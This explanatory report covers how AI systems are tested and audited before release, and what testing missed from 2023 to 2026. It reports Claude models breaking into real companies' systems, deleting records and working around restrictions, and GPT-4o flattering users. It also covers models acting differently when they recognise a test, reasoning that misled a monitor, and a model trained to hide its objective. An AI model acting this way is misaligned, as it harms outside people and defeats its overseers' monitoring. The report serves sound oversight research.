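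| Experiment | Unfinished programs | Valid completions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 software weaknesses | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| SQL injection with varied prompts | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Chip design | 18 | 198 | 28% |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | about 40% |

The researchers counted a completion as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness they were checking for, so they may have missed other vulnerable completions. But they also chose situations in which mistakes were likely. The 40 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure.

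The experiment with varied prompts is the most informative about causes. In the original task, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When the researchers added a securely written database function elsewhere in the file, none of 18 were, and when they added an insecure one, 17 of 18 were. This is good evidence that the surrounding code influenced Copilot's suggestions, and a programmer can act on it without knowing the mechanism. Smaller differences are less reliable. With a comment claiming that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw, the count was 12 rather than 6, which could easily be chance with so few completions.

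GitHub did not disclose Copilot's default settings or which parts of a file it sent to the model, and the preview had no version number. Anyone who repeated the study later might have been testing a different product. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of later research, reports that newer versions still produced insecure code. One study it covers found security issues in 24.5 per cent of the Copilot-written JavaScript snippets collected from real projects.

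### What an audit adds to a test

Pearce's team could publish its results, but no rule specified an acceptable rate of insecure code or required GitHub to respond. An audit is supposed to fill such gaps with a defined scope, criteria for judging the results and some provision for what happens next. Ideally, the auditor is independent of the people who built the system.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, nearly all of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure that a company could use on its own products before launch. It has five stages:

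1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. Mapping: they identify who built each part and begin a list of ways it could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the records of the data, the model and the design decisions, and note any that are missing.
4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
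5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, then agree on repairs with the engineers or recommend cancelling the product.

An audit needs more than a test score because the same error rate might be tolerable in one product and unacceptable in another. In a hypothetical example, one client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants software that screens reports of child abuse. The booth's mistakes might exclude people who express emotion differently, which the company could address with more varied training data and a manual button. A mistake by the screening software could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

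Setting the threshold is hard. Critical aircraft systems are allowed at most one failure per billion hours of use, but Raji and colleagues could offer no comparable figure for how equally a classifier should treat different groups, for example. They suggested that the field could develop such standards.

Auditors with more access are often less independent. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, and they can intervene before anyone is harmed. But they share their employer's interests, and Raji's team warned that their audits could turn into reputation management. External auditors are freer to criticise, but they usually see only outputs, often after launch. Google's search raters applied detailed written criteria, but they followed Google's rules and Google made the decision. Paying an outsider does not guarantee independence either. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the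 example of Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting before its accounting scandal.

An auditor could complete all five stages without anyone explaining how the model computes its answers. The main dispute is whether such an audit can be rigorous.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot assess a model rigorously if they see only its outputs. Their first reason is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. Auditors must guess which ones matter, and may never try the odd phrase that gets round a safeguard or activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted during training.

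The auditors' choice of inputs also affects the result. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying flaw. A system may also pass a statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning that the test did not trigger.

Another premise is that black-box access hides the separate parts of a system. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, someone who finds a way past it could get the dangerous answer. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because a language model's stated reasons often don't match the process that produced its answer.

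Part of the argument for wider access is that it lets auditors use better methods. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, which makes searching for harmful prompts much more efficient than trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such searches on openly available models and reusing the results. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, so ARC's inability to fine-tune GPT-4 weakened its conclusions about replication. Auditors who can read the training data may find the source of a problem there, as researchers did when they discovered child-abuse-related material in widely used datasets.

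Casper's team also expects a lot from interpretability. In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a model will flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of good replies. In practice, the test would rarely rule out flattery, because a capable model will probably represent what the user has just told it. Even if a classifier failed, the information might still be in the activations, because classifiers can miss it.

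The premises about black-box testing are convincing, but white-box auditors can't test every input either. They can search more efficiently, but nobody can yet explain a large model's mechanism fully enough to make the search unnecessary. White-box access therefore helps auditors find faults much more than it helps them show that none remain. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access is necessary for a rigorous audit but does not guarantee one.

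*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box methods work on any type of model, and the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. This position is compatible with Casper's argument. An auditor who had only the parameters and documents and never ran the finished product could miss faults that its users encounter every day.

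### Trade secrets and unreliable tools

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help outsiders work out its size and design. A version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several developers might pass knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

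Casper's team replies that other industries manage similar risks. Auditors could run their calculations through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could penalize leaks, as they do in finance. The team adds that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a good answer to blanket refusals, but the technical safeguards are unfinished. The team warns that some outputs that seem harmless could let an outsider reconstruct the parameters.

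Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for secure access protect the developer's privacy but let the developer see the tests. The developer could then prepare the model for those tests before the next audit, which is one of the problems deeper access is supposed to solve.

Another objection is that white-box tools may not be good enough to justify the trouble. Researchers have tested this by training models with a known hidden behaviour and measuring whether the tools help uncover it. *Pando* (2026) compared these tools with ordinary questioning. When a model explained its behaviour honestly, questioning worked at least as well as every white-box method. Some methods based on the model's internal calculations helped when it gave no explanation or a misleading one.

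*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed results with biases planted in models for medical settings. Three white-box tools all helped an AI auditor uncover biases about race, but one of them, which alters the model's activations, made the auditor worse at uncovering biases about age. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the model tended to state its bias (the correlation was 0.79). White-box tools are therefore most needed when a model does not state its bias, but even then they do not help reliably. It is also unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

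These results weaken the case for interpretability as an auditing tool in 2026. They are less relevant to fine-tuning and automated attacks, which also require deep access to the model but don't require understanding it.

### What evaluators could see in 2025 and 2026

In practice, evaluators had little of the access that Casper's team wanted. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the position in January 2026. The deepest known arrangements involved two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. As far as the report's authors knew, even these arrangements went no further than:

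- testing through an API, in some cases with the model's written reasoning visible
- versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals
- some unpublished documents and one staff interview
- private assurances from the company about specific claims.

Outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or access to internals, though some developers had begun to examine internals themselves before release. Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies sometimes changed a model during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or limited how many questions evaluators could send.

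The same report proposes four levels of assurance, and the best existing practice reaches the first. The fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, but the report describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Access also depended on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. This weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House wanted American authorities to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the US government had reversed its request that developers withhold unreleased models from AISI, according to a Telegraph report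 relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The United States had no federal requirement for general safety testing. The framework the White House completed in the summer of 2026 was voluntary and covered models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

### What the rules require

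Compulsory audits do exist for some uses of AI. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that these audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning differences in how often a tool favours each group. The usual measure is a ratio:

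impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, women's selection rate is 0.8 times men's. An auditor can calculate this ratio from a spreadsheet of past decisions, without access to the model. The auditor can use it to detect unequal treatment, but not to tell whether the tool relied on relevant experience or on something that correlates with gender.

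Few employers visibly complied at first. In the law's early months, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies. That count may have missed some, and an employer whose tools fall outside the law has nothing to publish. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

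American bank regulators have supervised models for longer, including those banks use to score borrowers and detect money laundering. In guidance from 2011, they asked banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, as well as how well its predictions matched events. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and parallel documents, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot. It also sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, so it cannot require an explanation of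 the internals even for the models it covers.

The European Union's AI Act applies more directly to frontier models. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the results. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. AISI has no comparable legal route to deeper access.

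Under a voluntary code of practice, external evaluators should receive "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not explain what each involves. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On their reading, a developer could sometimes satisfy the code without showing outsiders any of the model's internals.

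| Rule | What it covers | Force in late 2026 | Explanation of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | Compulsory, weakly enforced | Absent |
| US bank guidance | Banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | No enforceable standards | Optional; absent for excluded models |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | Compulsory, with fines | Optional |

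Casper's team points out that European law also gives some people harmed by an automated decision a right to an explanation. How much the law demands depends on what counts as an explanation. A bank could tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them without tracing the calculation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a stricter test in its work on explainable AI, requiring an accurate explanation to reflect the process that actually produced the output. No developer could yet fully meet that test for a large language model.

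## What did testing before release miss?

Developers who cannot explain how a model works have to predict its behaviour from tests. Most of the serious faults that developers missed between 2023 and 2026 were common in situations that the tests had left out. A model that passes every test can also have rare faults, but it is easy to calculate how common those could be.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

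Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that a developer runs n independent tests, drawn at random from those same uses. The chance that the model passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a perfect result would be an extraordinary fluke. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a perfect result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound:

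(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each person had sent one message in a week, a model that had passed all 10,000 of its tests could still have failed 150,000 times that week.

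The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Ten thousand sentences built from a hundred templates, as in CheckList, may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, because a model that handles one sentence from a template will probably handle the rest.

A more serious problem is that real use may differ from the tests. The failure rate in use is a weighted average over situations:

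failure rate = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₖfₖ

Here each u is a situation's share of real use and each f is the model's failure rate in that situation. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are very long, and that the model fails in a tenth of those and never in short ones. It will then fail in 1,000 of every million conversations. A developer who tests only short conversations will see no failures. After 10,000 tests, the developer will calculate a bound of 300 failures per million conversations, and after 10 million tests a bound of 0.3 per million, which is even further below the true rate.

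### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed the following month. Microsoft says its safety work on the product included red-teaming and automated measurements of harmful outputs in simulated conversations.

Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the intended tone. Microsoft had expected people to use it for search, but some were using it for entertainment or companionship.

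A long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain a bad reply, even if every reply carries the same risk. If one reply in a thousand goes wrong, about 0.5 per cent of five-reply conversations will contain a bad one, compared with about 5 per cent of fifty-reply conversations. Microsoft suspected that the risk per reply also rose in long conversations, because they could confuse the model.

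On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, and it began relaxing the limits within the week. By its own count, only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The session limit prevented the long conversations in which the model failed, so Microsoft didn't need to know why it failed, and it published no explanation based on the model's internals.

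Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". "Impossible" is too strong, because a tester could have tried a two-hour conversation like the one Roose had. Scott's argument is more convincing if it means that testers would not have thought to try this, since nobody saw a search engine as something to confide in.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

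OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had checked the update in four ways:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality
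- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause
- hands-on sessions with in-house experts, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks"
- a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some of the experts thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the unease of a few experts.

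OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In this stage of training, several reward signals score every reply, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

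A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

| Reply | Primary signal | User ratings | Total at weights 1 and 0 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the user ratings included, training favours the flattering reply, although neither reply has changed.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts their ratings. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

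OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even if its doubts were only qualitative. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It conceded that its tests would still miss some problems and that real use helps it spot subtler ones.

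OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. It is about training and includes no analysis of GPT-4o's activations. Eleven months earlier, Templeton and colleagues had found a feature related to sycophancy in another commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It is unknown whether a similar feature in GPT-4o would have given a useful warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview and very rare behaviours

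Rarity did matter in the next case. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card in April 2026, did well in its formal tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that card, reports that on automated tests of destructive actions the final version mostly scored 1 to 2 for both reckless tool use and deception, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored as high as 8 or 9. In a harsher test, where researchers supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as Opus 4.6.

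Anthropic learned of the most worrying behaviours from monitored use inside the company. In one example, the model used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. The most severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Automated monitoring found these rates:

| Behaviour | Share of completions | Chance that 10,000 random tests include a case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction | Under 0.01% | At most 63% |
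| Giving a subordinate agent more permissions than allowed | Under 0.01% | At most 63% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | At most 2% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | At most 2% |

The last column follows from the formula for clean tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs twice in a million completions, a developer would need about 1.5 million tests. Internal use can supply that many completions, on real tasks. Monitoring of internal use found no deliberate underperformance on tests, overt malice or long-term strategic deception, though this result also depends on how reliably the monitor detects such behaviour. Anthropic urged participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with the model, not to deploy the model without monitoring.

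Monitoring inside the company is still a kind of testing before wider release, and arguably a good kind. But employees are the subjects, and an agent can do real damage on a company's computers. Staff at an AI company also give a model different work than most customers will.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Later in 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its pre-release tests had caused harm. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and in September it disclosed a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data, called the flag. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

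| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
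| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised that it was not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation |

These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and no one stopped them. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR. Those transcripts contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

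The tests had therefore produced the evidence, but nobody had read it. A test that checks whether the model finds the flag measures hacking skill, so a model can score high without anyone noticing that it attacked the wrong network.

Anthropic wrote on 9 September that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of exposing the behaviour. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30 per cent of the time.

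An incident at AISI, the British institute, supports the same conclusion. AISI was testing Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards disabled and had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. If 9 in 43 is close to the true rate, 13 independent runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this behaviour at least once. The hard part was thinking of the right test and checking what the model had done.

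Explaining the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, the company regretted using Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The company changed its view after running experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company concluded that the model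 had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Evidence from inside the model came only at this stage, and Anthropic called it weak. Its analysis of Mythos 5's activations suggested that some of the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state, or express more confidence than that state indicated. The experiments that did most to overturn the July account used only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers also searched the training data and found no single root cause.

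The practical fixes came sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set stricter requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards.

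### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, from other evaluations and from internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

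The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

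CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic may have known for part of that time, so 81 days is only an upper limit on how long the company took to notice. A spam filter caught the tip before any safeguard at Anthropic did.

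In most of the October cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a behaviour Anthropic calls persistence. The same trait may raise a model's score on ordinary tests of usefulness, since a model that tries another approach solves more tasks. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic had found the problems in a review that began in July, and it acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Testing without the internet is safer but less like real use,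 where agents need the internet for much of their work. Faults that depend on live websites will therefore be harder to find before customers encounter them.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside one. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may mention the test in its writing or give no sign that it has recognized it.

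In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to judge which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on agents' transcripts than on chats.

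The models in that study date from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. It also measures how well a model answers when asked whether it is being tested, which may differ from how often it notices unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model said unprompted that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. It may have suspected one more often, because a model can register something without writing it down, and only its activations could then reveal it.

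Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real uses for tests. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, and misbehaves 1 per cent of the time otherwise.

failure rate in tests = 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

failure rate in use = 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%

The tests would understate the danger by a factor of four. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time in both settings, the factor would be 99. Running more tests would not help, because each would have the same bias.

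A model might also behave worse in tests than in use if it treats an exercise as harmless. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic recreated the incident for newer models, those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This could mean that the models are reckless, or that they can recognise an exercise and act accordingly, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

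Asking the model does not settle the matter, because Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. It also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no one outside would see its responses.

### What monitoring caught, and how late

One argument for releasing models on the strength of tests is that somebody did find each of these faults. Monitoring and user feedback exposed the fault in the GPT-4o update within days, and monitoring revealed behaviours of Mythos Preview that were too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Most of the consequences were also reversible. Microsoft shortened conversations, the murder tip went to spam, and OpenAI restored an old version in a day.

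This is a fair defence of monitoring, but the list includes only faults that somebody found, so we can't tell from it what share of faults monitoring catches. Detection was also slow when nobody was looking. The Opus 4.6 incident took about seven months to surface, and by then the damage was done. Going back to an earlier model does not recover the records that Opus 4.7 deleted from a real company's systems, or undo a decision that somebody made on GPT-4o's advice.

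Better monitors might shorten the delay. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the break-ins and found that the live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. But an offline monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

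Nobody has shown that knowledge of the models' internals would have prevented any of these faults, and simpler precautions would probably have prevented several. Longer test conversations might well have exposed Bing Chat's problem, and a sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update. Anthropic believes that the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Its researchers got only weak evidence from the activations even afterwards, when they had the transcripts and full access to the model. The same tools seem unlikely to have given a clear warning in advance, when nobody knew where to look.

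The easier precautions became obvious only after the faults did. Anthropic's tests now cover its known incidents, but the company expects that other gaps remain. The case for examining internals is strongest for Mythos 5, because its written reasoning misled both a monitor and, at first, the company's investigators. Evidence that did not depend on the model's account of itself would have been useful there, if it had been reliable.

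## When did evidence from inside a model first enter release decisions?

Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, almost six years after Google began using BERT in Search. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, said this was, to the team's knowledge, the first such audit of a frontier language model. Anthropic's system cards have since regularly included findings from model internals. But the release decisions with the clearest published reasons were based on other evidence.

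| Release | Evidence from internals | What it indicated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Suppressing activity linked to tests | Some good behaviour depended on recognising a test | General release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Text descriptions of activations | Unstated awareness of tests; a fault in the training data | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Features and text descriptions | Unstated signs of rule-breaking and concealment | Restricted, mainly because of hacking ability |
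| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Automated monitoring of activations | Awareness that some actions were transgressive | Fable general, Mythos restricted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | An investigator with interpretability tools | Awareness of tests tied to a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts | Fable general, Mythos restricted |

### Four teams look for a planted objective

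Before relying on evidence from inside a model, a developer needs to know whether it helps auditors find faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues tested this by deliberately building a model with a hidden objective, which was to write whatever a reward model would score highly, even where the reward model was wrong.

The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to avoid revealing the objective when asked. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

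Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages through an API, did not find it.

This result is encouraging for deeper access but is weak evidence for interpretability in particular. The successful teams could search the training data, where thousands of words about the biases of reward models were a strong clue. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API. The model was built for the exercise, and no release depended on the answer.

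### Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's signs of a test

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in tests than earlier models, but it often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour could have been a response to the test.

The interpretability team compared the model's features early and late in post-training, on transcripts from alignment tests. Some of the features that had grown most related to fake or suspicious content. The team then looked for directions in the activations that separated test-like texts from realistic ones. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

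d = average activations on test-like texts − average activations on realistic texts

Researchers can then push the model away from recognising a test by subtracting some multiple of d while it runs:

new activations = h − αd

Here h is the model's usual list of activations and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing the activations in this way is called steering. Everything else about the test stays the same, including the words the model reads.

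When the team suppressed these directions, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. The team used random directions as a control, since any large disturbance might make a model behave badly. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but still judged it better behaved than its predecessors. It released the model and treated the result as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic.

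The experiment let Anthropic estimate how the model would behave in the same scenario if it were less suspicious, which it could not do from transcripts alone. But the estimate depends on what the directions represent. Fake invoices, phishing emails and staged tests have a lot in common, so suppressing a direction for "this looks fake" might make the model less careful about all of them. Lost caution would then explain part of the extra misbehaviour, and using a random direction as a control cannot rule this out.

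### Turning activations into text and back

Steering requires researchers to choose in advance which concept to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to reveal what nobody thought to look for, in a form anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built them. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is trained to compress activations into a simpler description and rebuild them from it, but its description is a few paragraphs of English.

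1. Researchers run the model on a text and record its activations at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives these activations in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of them.
3. Another copy, cut off at the layer in question, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. This is the reconstructor.
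4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report success as the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations, so a description that contributed nothing would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

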